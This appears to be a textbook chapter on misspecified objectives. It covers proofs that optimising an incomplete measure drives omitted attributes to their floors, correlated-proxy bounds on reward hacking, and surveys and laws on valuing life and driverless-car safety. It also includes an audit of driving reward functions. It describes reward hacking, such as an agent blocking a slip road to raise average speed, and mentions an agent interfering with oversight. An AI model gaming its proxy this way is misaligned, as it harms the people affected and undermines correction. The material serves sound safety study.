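Theorem 1 concerns an agent whose changes settle at some final state s*. In that state, every omitted attribute is at its floor:

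$$s^*_k=b_k\quad\text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final state left an omitted attribute, such as a refinery's spare equipment capacity, above its floor. The agent could use up a little of that capacity and use the freed resources to increase purity. Its score would rise, because the measure includes purity but not spare capacity. So the agent had not yet reached its highest score, and the state was not final.

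Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result may not be bad, because the floor may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may be worth more than the loss.

### A refinery with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The invented example below applies the same mathematics to a refinery with four attributes: purity, yield, equipment reserve (how far the equipment is from its limits) and emissions margin (how far emissions are below the permitted level). Each attribute is at least 0, and their squares can sum to at most 100. People value all four equally, so utility is the sum of the four. The agent's score is purity plus yield.

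| Purity | Yield | Equipment reserve | Emissions margin | Agent's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the early trades gain a lot of purity for a small cut in the equipment reserve. Cutting the reserve from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of resources (49 minus 36), which raises purity from 1 to about 3.7. Near the end, cutting the reserve from 1 to 0 frees one unit, which raises purity only from 7 to 7.07. The agent makes both trades because the reserve has no weight in its score.

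As the score rises from 2 to 10, utility rises with it. An engineer who compared the two during this period could not tell whether the measure was sound, because they would rise together whether or not it had left anything out. The damage is also concentrated at the end, where the last step in the table adds about 1% of the total rise in the score but accounts for nearly a third of the fall in utility from its peak.

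Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, since scoring any two of the four leads to a utility of 14.1. Scoring three leads to 17.3, which is better than the starting point but worse than the achievable 20. An incomplete measure can therefore leave people better off, depending on where they started and how much it omits.

### When the loss has no limit

The refinery's losses are limited because no attribute can fall below 0. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an incomplete measure can lead to an outcome as bad as anyone cares to name. It depends on the set of states that are both possible and good enough:

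$$\{s:\; C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

Here u is any threshold for an acceptable state. The theorem requires this set to be *compact* for every u, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Pushing any attribute far enough up or down therefore leads to an impossible or unacceptable state.

If this condition holds, then for any incomplete measure and any u, however low, full optimisation brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. By compactness, some acceptable state has the highest score of all acceptable states. If the omitted attribute is above its floor in that state, the agent can reduce it to improve an attribute that the measure includes. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it is unacceptable. An agent that keeps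 approaching the highest possible score will eventually exceed the score of every acceptable state and so end up in an unacceptable one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the acceptable states do extend for ever, then there is some incomplete measure that an agent can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. For example, suppose a plant owner always values a unit of output twice as much as a unit of safety margin, and so would always give up one unit of margin for one of output. Scoring the plant on output alone leads to what this owner wants. The condition that acceptable states do not extend for ever excludes such preferences. It holds, for example, when the benefit of more output keeps shrinking relative to its cost, as most people would say it does for them.

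### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources, but some support each other. Smooth driving both saves fuel and is easier on the passengers, so a taxi scored on fuel economy will be fairly comfortable even if the measure omits comfort. This may hold only up to a point. The most economical speed on a motorway could be slow enough to endanger the traffic behind, and a taxi scored only on fuel would not be rewarded for going faster. If an omitted attribute needs no resources, the measure gives the agent no reason to reduce it or to protect it.

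The theorems also assume that the agent optimises the measure fully. In the refinery example, a weak agent that got stuck at a score of 10 would produce the best possible result, while a more capable agent would do harm with the same measure. A software upgrade can therefore make a measure unsafe after years of good results. Deliberately stopping early is difficult because the score doesn't show the best point to stop. Someone would have to monitor the equipment reserve and the emissions margin, which the measure leaves out.

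The lowest value the omitted attribute can take often matters most. Suppose another invented plant has only two attributes, output x and safety margin m, and x + m cannot exceed 100. A negative margin means equipment is running beyond its design limits. People value the result at 20√x + m, so each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before. The plant starts with an output of 25 and a margin of 75, worth 175. The agent's score is output alone.

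| Lowest possible safety margin | Final output | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| −300 | 400 | 100 |
| −800 | 900 | −200 |
| −9,900 | 10,000 | −7,900 |

The incomplete measure happens to lead to the best possible state when the floor is 0, but it leads to disaster when the floor is lower. A hard constraint or an independent shutdown system can raise the floor, which is a strong argument for having one, but it protects only the attributes it monitors. For example, a shutdown system that trips on high pressure will not stop an agent from letting the pipes corrode.

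### Limiting side effects or revising the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to stop the agent from changing any omitted attribute. If all of them stay constant, and the agent's measure matches the person's values for the other attributes, any gain in its score is an equal gain in utility. But a gain may not be possible. In the four-attribute refinery, keeping the equipment reserve and the emissions margin at 7 leaves only two units of resources for purity and yield, and the plant already divides them optimally. The agent therefore cannot raise its score, and utility stays at 16.

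This remedy is also hard to carry out, because the agent has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed for it. Researchers have tried limiting the agent's overall effect on the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

The other remedy is to let a person revise the measure, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the agent destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score before the next review. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off immediately. To avoid this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to improve something in its measure and wastes nothing.

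The person then has to choose which attributes to mention at each review. The choice depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, the extra utility from spending a little more of the limited resources on an attribute:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

If the measure includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small efficient change that raises the score also raises utility. In the refinery, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 0.5 for purity and yield and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the measure should score purity and yield. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. The person should switch the agent off at that point, when utility is 20.

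Revising the measure works only if the agent changes the world little between reviews and does not interfere with the person's ability to change its measure or switch it off. Monthly reviews of a refinery's controller may be frequent enough for corrosion but not for a pressure surge.

Combining the remedies can work better than using either alone. At each review, the person scores the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities and has the agent hold the rest constant. In the refinery, the agent could first balance purity against equipment reserve, bringing both to 5 and raising utility to 18. It could then do the same with yield and emissions margin, raising utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under the assumptions of both remedies, this procedure converges on the best possible state.

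Revising the measure in this way requires the person to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those the measure leaves out. The model therefore fits a designer who knows what matters but cannot put all of it into one formula. It is less useful to a designer who has never thought of an attribute, though regular reviews give them more chances to notice it.

### Correlated proxies

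Designers usually choose a proxy that, like the weight of a vacuum cleaner's dust bag, has gone along with what they want so far. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition. They start from a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving or the way operators already run a plant. A reward function is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces:

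$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]>0$$

In this formula, R is the true reward at a single step and R̃ is the proxy. Their averages under the reference policy are m and m̃, and their standard deviations are σ and σ̃. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion.

The definition excludes reward functions that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Laidlaw and colleagues say that *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, a mediocre result is not reward hacking if it is at least as good as what people had before.

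The correlation can fail once the agent leaves the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated motorway where a few automated cars help to regulate traffic. The true objective is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But an agent trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the slip road waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road for good, so data from their driving could not have shown that the proxy would fail.

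Small changes in individual actions can also add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a proxy that includes the cost of insulin can lead the agent to give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would. Each dose looks normal, but after many of them the patient's blood glucose is far outside the healthy range. An evaluation therefore has to check both that the agent's actions resemble a doctor's and that its patients end up in a similar condition to the doctor's patients.

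### A lower bound on true improvement

If a proxy is reliable near the reference policy, it should be possible to calculate how far an agent can safely move away. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive such a limit by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Their result is

$$\Delta\;\ge\; r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

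Δ is the change in average true reward when the new policy replaces the reference policy, and g is the change in average proxy reward. Each is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The other new quantity, χ², measures how much the behaviour has changed:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Here μ<sub>π</sub>(s,a) is the share of time the new policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less, and μ<sub>ref</sub> is the same for the reference policy. Dividing by μ<sub>ref</sub> gives more weight to changes in behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. If a taxi brakes late in 10% of its steps instead of 1%, this adds 0.81 to χ². An equal increase from 50% to 59% adds only 0.016.

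Each part of the bound has a simple meaning:

- r × g is the true improvement that comes with the improvement in the proxy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation is worth 0.8 of a standard deviation.
- √(1 − r²) is the size of the part of the true reward that is unrelated to the proxy. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.6. Omitted attributes can be in this part.
- √(χ² − g²) is the change in behaviour that the proxy gain does not account for.

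The minus sign reflects the worst case, in which all of that unexplained change harms what the proxy doesn't measure. Two invented policies show how the terms combine when r is 0.8.

| | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain, g | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Change in behaviour, χ² | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| r × g | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 |
| Lower bound on true change | +0.14 | −0.88 |

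The ambitious policy has the higher proxy score but is not guaranteed to be an improvement. It may still be the better policy, since the bound only describes the worst case. Both research groups use bounds of this kind in training, by rewarding the agent for a higher proxy score and penalising it for moving away from the reference policy. They tested the methods in simulators.

In the same units, an earlier bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is (g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r, which gives 0.125 for the cautious policy and −1 for the ambitious one. The 2026 bound is tighter because it allows for the change in behaviour that has already gone into raising the proxy. But it guarantees improvement for the same policies, because both bounds are positive exactly when g is greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ². The proxy gain must therefore be more than 60% of √χ² when the correlation is 0.8, and more than 87% when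 it is 0.5.

### What the bound depends on

Neither bound covers an agent that does something the reference policy never does. For that behaviour μ<sub>ref</sub> is zero, the correlation provides no information, and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The bounds therefore can't guarantee that new behaviour is good, even when it is. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, even within familiar behaviour, a policy can sometimes improve both the proxy and the true reward when no policy has a positive bound.

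Nobody can calculate χ² exactly in a realistic system, so both groups estimate it by training a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues warn that this network may fail to detect rare events outside the reference policy's usual behaviour, although those events should count most.

The correlation r is also unknown, because the true reward is not available as a formula. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score a sample of steps and calculating a confidence interval for r. If 100 independent samples give a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower figure reduces the cautious policy's guaranteed improvement from 0.14 to about 0.08.

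Rare disasters are a more serious problem for this estimate. Suppose that a taxi's true reward is the same as its proxy, except that a serious crash lowers the true reward by 1,000 times the proxy's standard deviation. Crashes happen in one step out of 10,000, whatever the proxy reward is. As with test trips, a sample of 1,000 steps would probably contain no crash. In such a sample, the correlation is exactly 1, and the bound seems to guarantee that any increase in the proxy is an improvement. The real correlation is about 0.1, and at that level the bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is more than 99% of √χ².

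The guarantee also depends on how good the reference policy is. If a refinery's operators have always neglected its neighbours, an agent that stays close to their behaviour may neglect them too, and this would not be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

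## Surveys and official rules on how much each value counts

Weighted sums, prices and hard constraints all need numbers, and an engineer who makes them up is deciding how much other people's time, health and safety are worth. Three sources are better. *Stated preferences* are answers to survey questions, such as how many years of life someone would give up to be free of pain. *Observed choices* are decisions people have made with their own time or money, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. *Official decisions* are values and limits that a public body has set.

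Surveys can cover any topic, but respondents don't face consequences for their answers. Observed choices have real consequences, though people may not have known the risks or had a better option. Official decisions can bind a designer, and are usually based on surveys, observed choices or both.

### Quality-adjusted life years

A medical system that aims for a "healthy patient" has to compare a drug that prolongs life with an operation that relieves pain. Health economists do this with the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls in between:

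$$\text{QALYs}=\sum_{i} q_i\,t_i$$

Here t<sub>i</sub> is the number of years a person spends in health state i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that state.

One way to find the weights is the *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a condition, such as severe arthritis, and asks the respondent to imagine living with it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the weight is 7/10, or 0.7. Researchers average the answers of many people, usually members of the general public.

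Suppose an operation costs £30,000 and raises a patient's weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years. It gains 2 QALYs at £15,000 each. A drug that costs £60,000 and adds three years of life at a weight of 0.7 gains 2.1 QALYs at about £28,600 each. The drug does slightly more for each patient, but a fixed budget spent on operations produces almost twice as much health. NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, for many years generally accepted those that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the British government announced that this range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. Such a range officially sets how much "healthy patient" counts against "reduced costs".

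Disabled people's organisations have long objected that the QALY gives less value to saving a disabled person's life. Suppose two patients need the same emergency treatment and would each live another 20 years with it, one in full health and the other with a spinal injury that has a weight of 0.6. Saving the first patient gains 20 QALYs and saving the second gains 12, although both may value their lives equally. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, made this objection in a 2019 report. Critics also point out that the public tends to think a disability is worse than people who live with it say it is. Since 2010, US law has barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

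Defenders reply that most assessments compare treatments for the same patients, so nobody is choosing between a disabled person and someone else. This answers the objection only partly, because at £25,000 per QALY the emergency treatment could cost up to £500,000 for the patient in full health but only £300,000 for the one with the injury.

A better reply is that the low weight also makes a cure valuable, and no single weight gives full credit for both saving the life and curing the injury. If researchers surveyed people with spinal injuries and got a weight of 0.9, saving the injured patient's life would count for 18 QALYs over 20 years, but curing the injury would gain only 2 QALYs instead of 8.

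The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit, therefore publishes another measure alongside the QALY. It counts every added year of life equally for all patients, and also counts better health in the years they would have lived anyway. This deals with the emergency case, but it gives the same score to a drug that adds a comfortable year and one that adds a year of severe pain.

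### The value of a statistical life

For fatal risks, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*. It comes from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk:

$$\text{VSL}=\frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in the chance of death}}$$

Suppose each of the 100,000 people in a town would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and the town could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million. It is not the price of any particular person's life, since hardly anyone would agree to die for that sum.

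American estimates mostly come from wages. Economists compare jobs that need similar skills but differ in how often workers die. If a job with an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 pays $1,420 more, the implied value of preventing one death is again $14.2 million. The calculation assumes that workers knew the risk and could have taken the safer job, which is often doubtful. Surveys avoid this assumption, but respondents struggle with tiny probabilities and often offer about the same amount for a risk reduction twice as large.

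The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). The figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. The department has used the same method since 2013, so the 22% rise reflects changes in prices and real incomes. Earlier increases were larger. The department's first value, set in 1993, was $2.5 million (*Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, 2008), and newer research helped raise it to $5.8 million in 2008.

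Even a large change in the dollar value assigned to a death may not affect a decision. In the earlier refinery example, valuing each of the ten deaths at $14.2 million instead of $10 million raises the cost of a release from $600 million to $642 million, which is still far too low to change the choice of setting.

The department deliberately applies the same value to everyone, whatever their age or income, even though people's choices imply different values. Poorer people would pay less for the same reduction in risk because they have less money, so a separate value for each neighbourhood would direct safety spending towards the rich.

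The performance measure for a driverless taxi also has to weigh risk against time. In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and most did. The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone estimated in 2004 that drivers in these states saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, which is an extra risk of death of 1 in 7.5 million for each minute saved. Assuming an hour is worth $20, the official value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, justifies an extra risk of 1 in 43 million to save a minute. A taxi that followed the states' choice would therefore accept nearly six times as much risk to save a minute as one that used the official value.

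### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports the best-known survey on whom driverless cars should save. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car with failed brakes that could stay on course or swerve, and each choice would kill different people or animals. The 13 dilemmas in a session varied the number of those at risk, their species, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving them required the car to swerve.

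The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. A group that included much of Latin America had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Visitors chose to take part, and most were university-educated men in their twenties and thirties, so the results do not represent whole populations.

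The format also forced people to favour one group over the other. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that most respondents wanted the car to treat both groups equally on features such as age, sex and status when they were given that option. A forced choice can therefore produce a ranking by age from people who would prefer the car to ignore age.

Another criticism is that such dilemmas are extremely rare and of little relevance to everyday driving. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the ethics of driverless cars should start with ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view. There the car has to weigh a small risk against a short delay, and a choice between two certain deaths doesn't show how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Comfort also matters, though the Moral Machine left it out. In *Principles and Reasons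 Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert called safety non-negotiable but added that uneasy passengers may intervene and create a risky situation.

Three of the Moral Machine's researchers, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, argued in 2019 that everyday driving also distributes risk between people. If a car passing between a lorry and a cyclist keeps a little closer to the cyclist, it moves some risk from its passengers to the cyclist. Over millions of trips, this could change who dies. They are right that the question of how to distribute risk arises every day, but the survey doesn't answer it, because knowing that someone would save five pedestrians rather than one passenger doesn't tell us how much room they would leave a cyclist.

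### How safe people want driverless cars to be

In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci describes a December 2024 acceptance survey that asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use a driverless car at different levels of safety.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful human driver | Share willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
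| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

These answers don't set a single threshold for when a car is safe enough. A firm that needs a third of the public as customers could settle for a car as safe as a human driver, while a government that wants majority support might ask for more. An earlier study in *Risk Analysis* put the requirement at four to five times as safe as human driving, as Claims Journal (2018) reported. One reason for such demands is that most people rate their own driving as above average, so a car that is safer than the average driver may not seem like an improvement to them.

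Many respondents also underestimate how dangerous the roads are. Suraci reports that their average guess for the number of people killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023 was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. Few US adults say they have ridden in a driverless car, according to a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people described in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

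Answers also depend on a question's wording and context. In *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles*, 26% of US adults supported driverless cars at first. Support rose to 50% after a description of how the cars could help older people, and to 54% after a description of how they could help people with impaired vision. Suraci's respondents also had to pick two priorities for UK transport, and 37% picked road safety, while 53% picked affordability. A designer who took weights from that question would put cost above safety, although the same people wanted a driverless car to be very safe before they would use it.

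Preferences also vary by country. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports the results of a YouGov poll in eight countries. In Singapore, 43% of people would feel comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 31% in the United States and 20% in Britain. The poll measured comfort rather than acceptable risk, so it doesn't show how much safer a car would have to be to win over the other 80% of Britons.

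### The British and German standards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The official law reform bodies had earlier considered two other standards, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and the average human driver. The people they consulted disagreed, so the bodies left the decision to ministers.

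The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. The department argues that this is already stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also found no measurable definition of a higher standard, and expects going beyond a planned UN regulation to delay the cars and their safety benefits. A stricter standard might therefore make each car safer but leave more journeys to human drivers for longer.

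The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, driving predictably and adapting to the weather. Most describe behaviour, whereas Russell and Norvig advise scoring results. The department's reasons are that Britain has too few driverless cars to test a target such as a percentage reduction in collisions, and that collision figures arrive only after officials must decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The transport secretary must instead check results through annual reports on the fleet. Until enough data exist, a car could behave as the principles require and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test.

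Germany's standard concerns results and differs from the British approach. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The second says that licensing these systems is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it calls "a positive balance of risks".

| Deaths a year | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
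|---|---|---|---|
| Present drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Careful and competent drivers | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Driverless fleet X | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Driverless fleet Y | 5 | 43 | 48 |

Fleet X has a positive balance of risks because it causes fewer deaths than present drivers, but it is less safe than careful and competent drivers. Fleet Y causes fewer deaths in total than either group of drivers, yet it kills more pedestrians and cyclists than drivers do now. The sixth British principle, which covers cases like this, is that manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft doesn't specify how large an increase is disproportionate.

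The German commission also ruled out choosing between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition, which conflicts with the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing the young. It allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

The German commission's rules are recommendations, but a 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of them binding. The law gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing one life against another by personal characteristics. The British principles are still a draft in late 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and Parliament has to approve the final version. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that robotaxis began carrying passengers in London that month, but with a safety driver behind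 the wheel. The department expects the UN regulation, which has a similar standard, to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

### Whose preferences count

Better surveys would not remove every disagreement, because people with the same facts can still disagree about how much harm is acceptable. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Most of the drivers thought that most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Casualty figures mainly reinforced people's existing views. Those who trusted drivers thought the numbers were proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who didn't trust them thought the numbers were high.

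Any way of combining such views favours somebody. Suppose 80 out of 100 people drive and want cars to leave cyclists 1 metre of space, while the other 20 cycle and want 2 metres. Averaging the answers gives 1.2 metres, a majority vote gives 1 metre, and counting only the cyclists, because they are the ones who might be hit, gives 2 metres. Using willingness to pay would give more influence to whichever group had more money.

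A vote on three options may not produce a ranking, for example if equal numbers of passengers, cyclists and residents disagree about a taxi's top priority.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Speed | Space for cyclists | Quiet |
| Cyclists | Space for cyclists | Quiet | Speed |
| Residents | Quiet | Speed | Space for cyclists |

Two of the three groups prefer speed to space, two prefer space to quiet, and two prefer quiet to speed. Whichever option the taxi firm chooses, a majority of the groups would prefer a different one.

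The same person can have conflicting preferences. In a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers. A manufacturer that surveys people as customers could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a regulator that consults the same people as citizens.

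One response is to guarantee each group some protection before adding up benefits, as the sixth British principle tries to do. The wording determines how strong that protection is. Clinch and Chamberlayne object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the seventh principle, that cars should be "considerate around" vulnerable people, seems weaker than the careful and competent standard.

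Someone also has to decide which attributes to include. More than 60% of Britons in the YouGov poll expected driverless vehicles to harm jobs, which the draft safety principles don't cover. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses job losses as well as congestion, accessibility and road danger. These local concerns can affect whether a service is approved, because the 2024 Act also requires a taxi-like driverless service to get consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

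## Audits of reward functions for driving

A designer can learn from surveys and laws how much people value safety, time and comfort, but a learning agent learns only from its reward function. Knox and colleagues checked whether published reward functions for driving rank trips the way people would. Their audit, released in 2021 and revised in 2022, covers 19 papers on *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward.

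The researchers included every paper on the subject that they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning conferences and journals, and added some from respected venues on automated driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the resulting 19 papers for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, the events that end a run, the length of a time step and the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts.

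The audit has eight checks. Some failures show that a reward function has a fault, and others are only warnings.

| Check | What counts as failing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The agent earns reward for behaviour thought to help, with no guarantee that this is harmless | Fault |
| Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse gets the higher total | Fault |
| Indifference point | The reward function accepts more risk than people do | Fault |
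| Learnable loophole | Trained agents repeatedly misbehave because it earns reward | Fault |
| Missing attribute | A result that people care about has no effect on the total | Warning |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same result | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem the agent had to solve | Warning |

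### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping* means giving an agent extra reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will help it succeed. A car that earns points only on arrival may drive at random for a long time before earning any, so designers also reward or penalise behaviour along the way. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought that two more arguably did. Some agents earned points for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles. Others lost points for leaving the centre of the lane, for not steering straight ahead or, in one case, for having the turn signal on.

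Such hints are usually right, but they are wrong in some situations. One of the reward functions deducted points for every lane change. If a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably at the edge of the road, a careful driver moves over, and the penalty discourages this. The penalty was only 0.01 points, while the agent could earn up to 1 point in each two-second step, but the reward function had no term for pedestrians to offset it. In a racing game, another team found that its cars stayed in the middle of the track, even where a different line would have been faster, because the reward function favoured the middle.

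There is a safe way to give hints, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent's extra reward at each step is the change in potential. Without discounting, the extra rewards over a run add up to

$$\sum_{t}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

Suppose a taxi's potential is the number of kilometres it has covered towards its destination, and drops to zero when the run ends, whether the taxi has arrived, crashed or run out of time. The taxi earns a point for each kilometre of progress and loses all these points at the end. Driving in circles also earns nothing overall. The points can speed up learning, but every policy gets the same total from them, so they cannot change which policy is best.

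Eight of the ten papers in the close study used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or offered a guarantee of this kind, and only two acknowledged the shaping.

### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues tested the reward functions' order of preference by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the trip would prefer the parked car. They could score nine of the ten reward functions, because the tenth was for a task in which collisions were impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total than staying parked, although one of these was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

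The table shows their results for five tasks. Three used CARLA, an open simulator of town driving, and another used LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds.

| Task | Length of trip | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, original reward | 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, with a motion planner | 1 km | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| CARLA, roundabout | 125 m | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
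| Turning at a junction | 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

CARLA's original reward gives the agent a point per metre, so driving 500 metres earns it more points than it can lose in a crash. The version with a motion planner penalises a parked car for not travelling at the desired speed. On the audit's assumptions, the car loses about ten points a second overall, so five seconds of waiting loses it about as many points as the 50-point penalty for a collision.

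(For LeTS-Drive, the audit prints −515.71 as the total for the crash, which leaves out a term for speed. The table uses the full formula, which matches the audit's final result.)

### The indifference point

A reward function can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still tolerate a great many crashes. The *indifference point* is the level of risk at which it rates driving and staying parked as equally good. If p is the share of trips that succeed, and the rest crash halfway, this happens when

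$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where G is the total reward of a trip. Solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

For each crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips. Each of these covers the full length of the trip, L, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half of it. The distance per collision at the indifference point is therefore

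$$\text{km per collision}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

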